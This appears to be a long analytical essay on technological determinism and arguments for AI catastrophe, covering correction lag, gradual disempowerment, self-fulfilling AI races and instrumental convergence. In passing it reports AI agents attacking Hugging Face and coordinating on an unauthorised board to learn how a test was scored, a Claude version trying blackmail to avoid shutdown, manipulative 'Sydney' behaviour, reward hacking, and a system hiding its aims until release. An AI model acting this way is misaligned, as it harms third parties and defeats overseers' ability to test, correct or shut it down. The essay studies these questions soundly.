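Many side effects stay limited even when nobody corrects them for a long time. Britain kept its window tax until 1851, and owners bricked up windows to avoid it, but each house had a limited number of windows to brick up. A side effect gets out of control when its harm grows faster than people correct it.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a harm doubles at a steady rate, and twelve months pass before anyone corrects it. During the delay it grows by a factor of:

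2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

A harm that doubles every four months grows eightfold (2³). One that doubles every two years grows by about 40 percent (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41).

Suppose people respond once a year, and each response removes 80 percent of the accumulated harm. The first response leaves the slow harm at about 28 percent of its original size, but the fast harm at 1.6 times its original size. The fast harm will keep growing from year to year even though every response removes most of it. Responding every six months would be enough to prevent this year-to-year growth, because the fast harm would grow only 2.8-fold between responses, and each response would leave it at about 57 percent of its size six months earlier.

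Delay is more dangerous if the harm can become irreversible. If a harm becomes permanent at five times its original size, the fast harm reaches that size in about nine months, before the first yearly response. The slow harm would take more than four and a half years, even if nobody responded.

Four months is close to recent doubling times for some measures of AI capability, but harm does not have to grow as fast, and no harm can double forever. The example shows only that the same institutions can respond quickly enough to one technology and too slowly to another.

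Correction can also fall behind when a technology outgrows the rules written for it. When the Titanic sailed in 1912, British regulations, which did not foresee ships of its size, required only 825 lifeboat places on a ship that could carry 3,547 people. According to *Technology in Society*, 1,522 of the 2,227 people on board died. Regulators could have changed the rules while shipowners were ordering larger ships, but nobody could add lifeboats after the Titanic hit the iceberg.

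### Collingridge's dilemma

The philosopher David Collingridge described a dilemma that helps explain why correction often comes late. By the time people learn how a technology affects society, they have lost much of the power they had to control it early in its development. In their first winter with snowmobiles, for example, the Skolt Sami could easily have gone back to reindeer sleds, but they had little reason to. Hughes's concept of technological momentum is one explanation of why control becomes harder.

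Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, also philosophers, added a second version, in which a technology changes the values people use to judge it. The textbook's example is privacy. Most live music venues banned photographs until nearly everyone in the audience had a phone with a camera. Similarly, people who grow up confiding in AI companions might not mind a loss of privacy or independence that would have appalled their grandparents. Society might then fail to correct that loss because people no longer see it as a problem.

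The Collingridge dilemma describes a tendency, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and still can. Early warnings about AI should help, but many experts dispute them, so governments may not accept expensive restrictions before there is clearer evidence. Collingridge's own remedy was to favour technologies and decisions that are easy to correct, which does not require anyone to predict the effects. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping enough trained staff to run its operating theatres if it had to switch off its AI system.

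### Misaligned goals as a product of training

The control premise could come true as a side effect of how developers train AI systems. Developers give a model tasks, score what it does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, rather than writing its goals line by line. If the model can also score well by doing something they do not want, the same process can strengthen that behaviour and could leave the model with an aim they did not intend.

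The break-in at Hugging Face may be an unintended consequence of training, because rewarding high scores could well lead agents to look for how an evaluation grades them, but the incident does not prove that training was the cause. OpenAI certainly did not intend the attack. Researchers had long warned that AI systems might cheat on their tests, but Hugging Face would not have known from such a general warning to expect intruders. OpenAI could still respond afterwards, as its pauses showed.

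An older case shows how an unintended product of training can spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a volatile character that called itself Sydney and could be manipulative or hostile. Users posted the conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney entered the text that companies use to train later models. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B easily falls into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

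Microsoft could change its own chatbot, but it could not remove text about Sydney from everyone else's training data. Correction has still kept up so far, since the actual harm has been small and companies now usually modify the models they offer to customers to prevent Sydney-like behaviour.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about a much larger process, which they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Voters and customers exert some influence deliberately, but people also have influence because these systems don't work without them. Workers' pay has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

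If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies will replace their workers, who will then have less money to spend. Governments will get more of their tax revenue from AI profits, so they will have less reason to keep citizens educated, healthy and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. In the milder version of their scenario, people remain comfortable but lose their influence. In the extreme version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

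This scenario does not require the control premise. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can happen even if each AI system does what its operators ask. Ordinary commercial adoption would satisfy the deployment premise, so the argument depends mostly on the correction premise.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives several reasons to think correction would fail. The economy might grow quickly throughout, so the usual statistics would look good. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. Solutions in one area can also cause problems in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would no longer need their taxes.

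Kasirzadeh's version ends more suddenly. She contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

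The accumulation of harms matters because the same attack might do much less damage to a healthier society. Kasirzadeh argues that as harms build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to make the others worse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where minor emissions add up to a significant total.

An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but the world largely recovered from it, so her scenario needs some further reason why the damage would be permanent. She acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs testing with simulations.

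The evidence for gradual disempowerment is also thin so far. If workers' share of the US economy has been stable for a century, it showed no sign of the process when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. They could fairly reply that the share might fall only after changing course had become difficult, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the effort to manage the risk would have to come after companies have built the systems, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. Governments could intervene in many places, but they could not end the danger by switching off a single AI system.

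### Whether conflict and resistance would change the outcome

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that both scenarios include feedback that worsens the risks but none that could reduce them, such as organised resistance. He thinks they therefore portray people as onlookers while society slides towards disaster.

Jedlička has plenty of historical examples of resistance to technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

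He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. These differences make him doubt that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

His most original suggestion is that society might undergo a "social singularity", a sudden change that people bring about because they expect AI to reach a dramatic threshold. This reaction could be strong enough to prevent AI from ever reaching that threshold. Merton described a similar effect in 1936, when he argued that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent the misery.

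Jedlička overstates how much the scenarios leave out. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests, riots, wars and citizens who resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. She also allows for local recoveries, and lists as an open question how to tell when corrective feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. But he is right that conflict only makes things worse in her scenario. She does not explain why a mass movement could not force governments to change course before the blackout.

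Kulveit and colleagues give a better answer by explaining why resistance might stop working. A strike has little force if the employer can replace the strikers with AI. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent. AI surveillance might also let it stop a protest before it began. If countries take different paths, they worry that those that give up some of AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence will become weaker than those that do not. This is Dafoe's competitive mechanism again, and an international agreement could weaken it.

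"Gradual Disempowerment" does not treat the loss of human influence as inevitable. It says that people can currently intervene, and it proposes taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and better ways to measure how much influence people have lost. That makes its position soft determinist, although it also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

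Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a revolt that late might fail.

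The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. In the illustrative example, a harm that doubled every two years shrank because each yearly response removed 80 percent of it. If people lost so much leverage that each response removed only 20 percent, the same harm would grow by about 13 percent a year. Even a slow-growing harm can outpace correction if people become less able to correct it. Jedlička's strongest point is that people can react to forecasts, so they could organise while employers and governments still need them. The Hollywood writers won some limits on the use of AI in 2023, when the studios still needed them.

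## Belief in inevitability as a cause of what happens

Jedlička hopes that forecasts about AI will provoke people into preventing what they predict, but a forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In 1948 Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The building premise could come true in a similar way, if people build dangerous AI because they believe somebody is bound to build it.

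### Efficiency as an unquestioned standard

On Bimber's norm-based account, technology seems to develop by itself because a society has made efficiency or progress a standard that nobody questions. Suppose a town library is considering self-service machines, and its managers compare only the cost of each loan. The machines are cheaper, so the managers can honestly say they had no choice, but only because nobody counted the value of talking to a librarian. If every library, hospital and factory decides this way, machines will spread as predictably as if a law of nature required it.

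The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the best-known version of this idea. He used the term *la technique* for the pursuit of maximum output for minimum input, which covers much more than machines (Swer 2014, *Determining technology*). He thought this pursuit had driven most other values out of decisions about technology. Merritt Roe Smith ranks him among the three key determinist thinkers, but according to the lecture notes *Technological Determinism*, Ellul thought technology was becoming autonomous because people had abdicated responsibility for it, not because this was inevitable.

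Efficiency is often a means to profit, so the norm may belong to markets more than to technology. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, quotes the historian Rosalind Williams, who calls the problem "market determinism reified in a technological product", where "reified" means treated as a thing rather than an abstraction. Leo Marx thought the word "technology" was especially prone to this. According to The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011), he objected to talk of where technology is taking us because it hides relations between people. For instance, "AI is replacing illustrators" leaves out the publishers who decided to stop paying them.

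In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), Wyatt argues that determinism survives outside universities even though scholars have rejected it as a theory. People with a stake in a technology still use it as a justification, because they don't have to defend a choice if the technology was inevitable. She thinks it is not enough for scholars to call the doctrine crude or dismiss it as "false consciousness on the part of actors", since a false doctrine can still influence what people do.

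Dotson describes how political decisions can make a belief in inevitability look correct. If citizens believe that nobody can steer technology, they will expect their government only to help them adapt to it. The government then leaves the decisions to companies, and technology really does escape public control. His example is the word "agribusiness". Powerful people in the mid-twentieth-century United States used it to present large-scale industrial farming as the inevitable next stage of agriculture. Farm policy shifted towards supporting corporations, and people who want smaller, more local farms are still struggling against the results. Dotson claims only that the word was one factor in this shift. Large farms might have spread without it, because they could often produce food more cheaply.

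### How a race can confirm the belief behind it

Companies and governments that are able to build advanced AI can fall into a similar circle.

1. Each developer believes that its rivals will build a dangerous system whatever it does.
2. It concludes that holding back would not prevent the system, and would only let a rival have it first.
3. So it builds, or builds faster.
4. Its rivals notice, and become more confident that others will build.
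5. Somebody builds the system, and everyone seems to have been right.

An AI race that happened because people believed it was inevitable would look the same as one that really was inevitable, so a race is not evidence that it was unavoidable.

The belief that a rival will build a technology can lead a country to build it even if the belief is false. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States set out to build a bomb before Germany did, and succeeded. Technology and Society says that Germany never mounted a sustained effort, and that Einstein deeply regretted signing the letter.

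Writing about AI catastrophe could encourage a government to build superintelligence sooner, if it believes the technology would be immensely powerful but doubts MIRI's claim that it would kill its builders too.

Belief can also attract money and staff. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the researcher danah boyd (2024) says that venture capitalists want deterministic predictions in sales pitches, and that people who make optimistic ones often gain more funding and power. She cites a study of NASA by Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who found that scientists project their current work into a confident plan for the future, which helps teams work together and cope with uncertain funding. An AI company that predicts superintelligence within five years may therefore make it more likely, even if the prediction doesn't alarm any rivals.

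### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini examine where confidence about the future of AI comes from. They divide writers into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form:

- Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable.
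- Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think it is likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible.
- Weak skeptics, such as Modis, also forecast the distant future, but expect growth to level off.
- Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such long-range forecasts are meaningless or not worth prioritising.

Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone can both be strong transformationalists, because the labels don't depend on whether the change would be good.

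Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge cannot settle the dispute. A transformationalist has to believe that intelligence does not require biology, that people could recognise it in a machine, that the distant past is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They think there is no scientific proof of any of these beliefs.

They also suspect that confident forecasts have influenced cautious ones. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead, but many of those experts may have absorbed the same ideas. In the more recent survey, only 31 percent of the people contacted replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the surveys' results were wrong.

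They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks. Their most important claim is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Anyone who believes AGI is coming has a strong reason to build it first. They hope that a better appreciation of the uncertainty would give governments and companies more room to choose.

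That hope seems only partly justified, because a company does not need certainty to join a race. A 20 percent chance of winning $5 trillion is worth $1 trillion on average, so a weak transformationalist has nearly as good a reason to invest as a strong one. Companies that were uncertain could no longer claim that they have no choice, but they would still have most of the incentive. Fisher and Severini also base the link between belief and competition mainly on Vinge's reasoning, not on a study of how companies decide.

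### What would happen if the belief changed

If belief in inevitability drives the race to build AI, we should expect developers to slow down when they stop believing that others will build it. Whether they would slow down depends on what they want.

Suppose a developer gives 10 points to a world in which nobody builds a dangerous system, 4 points to building one itself, and 0 points to a rival building one while it holds back. Let p be the probability that some rival builds one if this developer does not. Holding back is then worth 10 × (1 − p) points on average, which is more than the 4 points for building whenever p is below 60 percent.

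A developer that sees a 90 percent chance of others building expects only 1 point from holding back, so it builds. At 30 percent it expects 7 points from holding back, so it holds back. If every developer has these preferences, they race when they all expect a race and hold back when they all expect restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player would cooperate if it could be sure that the others would.

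Small doubts about each rival can add up. If a developer has five rivals and each has an independent 20 percent chance of building in secret, the chance that at least one does is about 67 percent, and the developer builds too. If inspections cut each rival's chance to 5 percent, the chance that at least one builds falls to about 23 percent, and the developer holds back. Inspections may therefore do more to end a race than speeches about human agency.

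But suppose the developer gives 12 points to building the system itself, perhaps because it expects enormous profits. It will then build even if it is certain that nobody else would, so its belief about its rivals no longer matters. Only a change in what it wants, or in what the law allows, would stop it.

The atomic bomb shows how one motive can replace another. Fear of a German bomb helped start the American project, but Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended that possibility. By then the United States had spent heavily on a nearly finished weapon and was still at war with Japan. It tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

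### What AI leaders said in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sounded like a strong transformationalist in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an essay in which he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". By September he was calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He uses the title of a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as the name of his goal, and his essay links to the letter.

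Sam Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman also promised that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators. This is some evidence that AI companies are in an assurance game, because Anthropic made a commitment without waiting for its competitors and its main competitor promised to match it. Inspection by the evaluators could also lower each company's estimate of p, and Amodei calls them the key step for making commitments verifiable.

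However, the leaders still believed that somebody would build more powerful AI. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He also warned that declining to build the technology might simply hand it to authoritarian powers, which is the second step of the self-fulfilling race. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would weaken the deployment premise but barely affect the building premise.

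Amodei gave two reasons for his proposal: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A change of mind about inevitability did not prompt it, and the attack may have mattered more to him than talk about human choice. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

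Governments were less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". CBS News (September 2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* that Trump later said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

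If Trump's remark reflects a fear that China will win, an agreement with reliable inspections might reassure him. If he mainly wants the United States to win, he would presumably continue even if China stopped. His administration has accepted some cooperation, agreeing with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. He also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to embedding evaluators.

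Companies have a financial motive that does not depend on what their rivals believe. Quartz reports that Amodei's January essay described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he doubts that the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He favors regulation that changes what companies can profit from, whatever their leaders believe about the future.

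In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the risk. Yet he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

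Only the argument about authoritarian states depends on what rivals will do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi therefore asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, better inspections and a treaty might persuade him to support one. Zvi presumes that he would not, in which case Anthropic would keep building even if it were fully confident that everyone else would hold back.

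Zvi also argues that Anthropic's strategy speeds up the race. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that competitors copy its safety practices, but a leading company also pushes its competitors to build faster. Zvi says the evaluators have been only a partial success because companies, protecting their intellectual property, have not given them as much access as employees have. Inspectors who cannot see everything will do less to reassure a suspicious rival.

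The norm-based account therefore supports the building premise only as a forecast. People can make the premise false, because the forecast depends on beliefs and values that company and government leaders could give up, and on incentives that governments could change. When the head of an AI company calls superintelligence inevitable, he is partly predicting what his own company will do.

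## When the technology is itself an agent

Winner used "autonomous technology" as a figure of speech in 1977. People designed, bought and used the machines he had in mind, though nobody directed their combined actions. Norms and self-fulfilling races also work through people's decisions. Arguments for AI catastrophe add the possibility that a machine could select actions toward a goal without a person choosing them, which railways and power stations could not do.

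### Three senses of autonomy

People who call AI autonomous can mean at least three different things.

- Unsteered development: AI develops along a path that people do not effectively choose. This is the autonomy thesis applied to AI.
- Unsupervised operation: an AI system carries out a task without a person approving each step.
- Unintended aims: an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, as the control premise says it may.

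Any of these can occur without the others. Barbed wire and the machine gun produced a stalemate that no general chose, but neither could act. A robot lawnmower works unsupervised, but it only cuts grass, as its makers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a software agent that researchers rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Nobody intended that aim, but the researchers could watch the agent and end the experiment.

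Some disputes about whether AI is autonomous come from mixing up these senses. Suppose an engineer leaves an AI agent to repair some software overnight and tells a historian that AI is now autonomous. The historian replies that companies decide what AI to build and that governments could stop them. Both are right, because the engineer means that the agent works without supervision, while the historian means that people still steer how AI is developed. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an agent that helps determine its own future, but they can still accept that AI agents work overnight without supervision.

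Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that they used "autonomy" to mean self-control, self-sufficiency and self-awareness. One paper stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The control premise does not require such awareness. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) complain that films have misrepresented the concern by showing conscious machines that decide to destroy people.

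Bareis and colleagues' warning about loose language is fair, but they reviewed only papers in two academic databases, which leaves out most of the books and online essays in which people have argued that AI risks catastrophe.

### Whether a claim about an acting machine is determinist

Suppose an AI system cuts off a country's electricity while pursuing an aim nobody intended. A feature of the technology, its aim, has caused the blackout, and no person chose to cut the power. This is the shaping thesis in an unusually literal form. It also meets one of Bimber's two conditions for technological determinism, that the claim must rest on features of technology itself. Most claims about railways meet this condition less well, because the effects of railways depended on what farmers and merchants did with them.

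On the other hand, the claim is about particular systems, which people design and can decline to run. It is more like an engineer's prediction that a certain boiler will burst at a certain pressure than a theory of history. Bimber's other condition, that the outcome could not have been otherwise, is not met as long as somebody could leave the system switched off.

A Belgian who predicted in early 1940 that the German army would overrun his country was judging the strength and intentions of an opponent. This did not make him a determinist of any kind, even though Belgium could do little to prevent the defeat. If the invaders had been machines from a German factory, his reasoning would have been much the same, and it would be odd to call him a technological determinist only for that reason. So predicting that an artefact will cause an outcome does not seem to be enough to make someone a determinist.

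The comparison is less helpful to people who stress that we can decline to run AI systems, because Belgium had no say in whether the German army existed. Most countries are in a similar position because they have no leading AI company, so whether "we" can decline to run a system depends on who "we" refers to.

Armies also respond to threats. A critic of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who argue that attempts to align powerful AI may well fail, pointed out that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. The philosophers reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power. Humanity might have no way to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

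An introduced species is a closer match, because somebody has to introduce it. In 1935 officials in Queensland released cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, spread across northern Australia without anyone directing them, and poisoned native predators. Nobody has managed to get rid of them. A biologist who had warned that the toads would be impossible to recall once released would have been stating a conditional inevitability, without claiming that Queensland was bound to import them.

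AI differs from toads in ways that favour both sides. Developers can test an AI system and change it before release, which nobody could do with a toad. But a capable AI system, unlike a toad, might work out what its developers want to see and behave accordingly until it is released.

In both comparisons, the prediction is about what something will do once it is there. A machine that acts can therefore give the shaping thesis a mechanism that works without human decisions along the way, but it does not support the autonomy thesis, because the machine's aims cannot explain why people built it.

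### Instrumental convergence as a law about agents

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If it is true, an AI system with an odd but harmless-sounding aim might still be dangerous. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists the four drives he thought almost any efficient goal-directed system would have: to become more efficient, to protect its goals from change, to gain resources and to avoid being switched off. Nobody has to program these drives in. For example, a chess computer whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on until the game ends.

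If the claim is true, it is like a law about agents, not about history. Like Ohm's law, it would hold in any country and under any government, for anything that met its conditions. It does not imply that anyone will build such an agent, whereas Heilbroner's sequence of inventions was about what societies would build and in what order. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says it is not obvious that highly capable AI has to be an agent. He expects people to choose to build agents because they can replace human labour and could be worth a lot of money.

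The argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, as Tarsney sets it out, needs several more premises. It goes roughly like this.

1. People build AI agents, which have goals and do whatever they believe will best achieve them.
2. Power, including survival, resources and information, is useful for most goals.
3. So agents tend to seek power by default.
4. Intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals, and aligning an agent is hard. Developers therefore cannot be very confident before release that they have removed this tendency.
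5. An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power could do catastrophic harm.
6. So building such agents is catastrophically risky.

The fourth step relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The argument would also support the part of the deployment premise that concerns systems gaining reach without anyone granting it.

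The conclusion is about risk, so it is far weaker than hard determinism. Vold and Harris's version is weaker still, since its conclusion is only that people could possibly build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Tarsney does not endorse the whole argument because he is unsure how hard alignment will be.

### From useful power to catastrophe

A simple calculation makes the third step look compelling. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of 99 outcomes if it stays on, but only one if it lets people switch it off. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 99 percent chance that it will avoid shutdown. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a far more general theorem of this kind. Roughly, of all the ways to shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, at least as many favour keeping more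 options open as favour keeping fewer.

Thorstad replies that this way of counting proves too much. He replaces the single shutdown outcome with Dreamland, a place that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 9,900 different outcomes, the same calculation gives a 99 percent chance that the agent will go there. Either developers have an easy way to make agents safe, or the calculation is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting outcomes are much alike. In the second case, the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

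He thinks it isn't, because agents do not get their values by shuffling. A man who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Adding more crimes to the list does not make him more likely to commit one. That depends on how the man came to have his values. For an AI system, this means its design and training, which Turner's model leaves out.

Thorstad's main objection is that people slide between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals, a stronger one is that the agent will pursue power, and the strongest is that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He finds that defenders of the catastrophe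 argument mostly support the weakest claim, although their argument depends on the strongest.

Thorstad offers evidence that AI systems can have scruples too. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a model's answers in a conversation may differ from its actions during a long task. Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which models behaved much worse, including one in which a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent a shutdown.

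Such tests also have limits. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that much more evidence is needed to show that AI systems would be hard enough to shut down to cause a catastrophe. An agent that resists shutdown when little is at stake might not resist when doing so would lead to human extinction, particularly if it has many goals and some of them concern people.

Other critics attack parts of the thesis. Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but, as Tarsney reports, does not think power is one of them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rational agents must protect their goals from change, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. For example, someone who gives up on running a marathon no longer has a reason to train for one. This objection seems to have little bearing on the drives for resources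 and survival, since an agent can need both while it still has the goal.

Another version of instrumental convergence does not rely on agents. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* quotes Rob Bensinger's claim that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone if somebody carried it out. On his view, the danger comes from the task rather than the character of whatever performs it. But AI systems do not pick plans at random. How dangerous a system's plans are depends on how it searches for them, which brings back Thorstad's question about design and training.

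Tarsney's partial defence of the thesis answers an earlier paper by Thorstad. He shows that power is a convergent goal in some precise senses, but also that this often doesn't let us predict what an agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first option, because it is then certain to be satisfied, whereas the second gives it a 92 percent chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which raises its chance from 11 percent to 25 percent, so neither option gives more power to every agent.

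An agent with absolute power, however, can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it gets what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for such power.

Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected value, and he mostly leaves aside agents that object to seizing power as such. Thorstad is one such agent, since he would not rob the bank. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. That is fair, but developers know something about their agents, because they train them.

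Cappelen and colleagues need much less from the thesis. They ask how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly (for instance, by constantly destroying and replacing it), and how likely a catastrophe would then be. Multiplying invented figures of 50, 30 and 20 percent gives a 3 percent chance of catastrophe by this route. They say a chance of a few percent is enough for their purposes, since they never claimed alignment was bound to fail.

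Thorstad seems right that instrumental convergence alone does not predict catastrophe. It becomes worrying when an agent could realistically gain near-absolute power and its training has not given it strong reasons to refuse it. Even if instrumental convergence is a law, developers can affect its conditions.

### Critics who deny that machines act

Some critics object to the idea of machine agency. In *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023), Lewis writes that experts who believe AI will develop its own agency are indulging in "an extreme form of technological determinism", by which he means the strongest form of the shaping thesis. He argues that technologies have changed society only because people adopted them and adapted them to their needs, and he accuses the pessimists of treating machines as agents and humans as passive objects.

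Lewis is right that people have to adopt a technology before it can change much. But a company adopts an AI agent by switching it on, which does not determine what the agent will do next. Calling a machine an agent does not make people passive, any more than an invading army makes its opponents passive. The experts he criticises had just called for a pause in AI training, so they evidently did not think people were powerless.

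The policy scholar Milton Mueller made a more academic case in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* whose subtitle calls AGI an "illusion" that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. According to Georgia Tech, where he works, Mueller found no agreed definition of AGI, which the university describes as an all-powerful and fully autonomous superintelligence. He thinks people impressed by how AI works are not very good at placing it in its social and historical context. In his view, society shapes how far AI can go, and the right policy depends on the application.

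This is a strong objection to unsteered development, and to anyone who assumes, without explaining how, that a system will be all-powerful. It is weaker against unsupervised operation and unintended aims, because a system can operate unsupervised and pursue unintended aims without being general or all-powerful. An investigator does not need a definition of AGI to establish that an AI agent broke into a company's computers. Mueller published the article in December 2025, and within a year investigators had several such cases.

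### What AI agents did in 2026

The largest case was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board while supposedly isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

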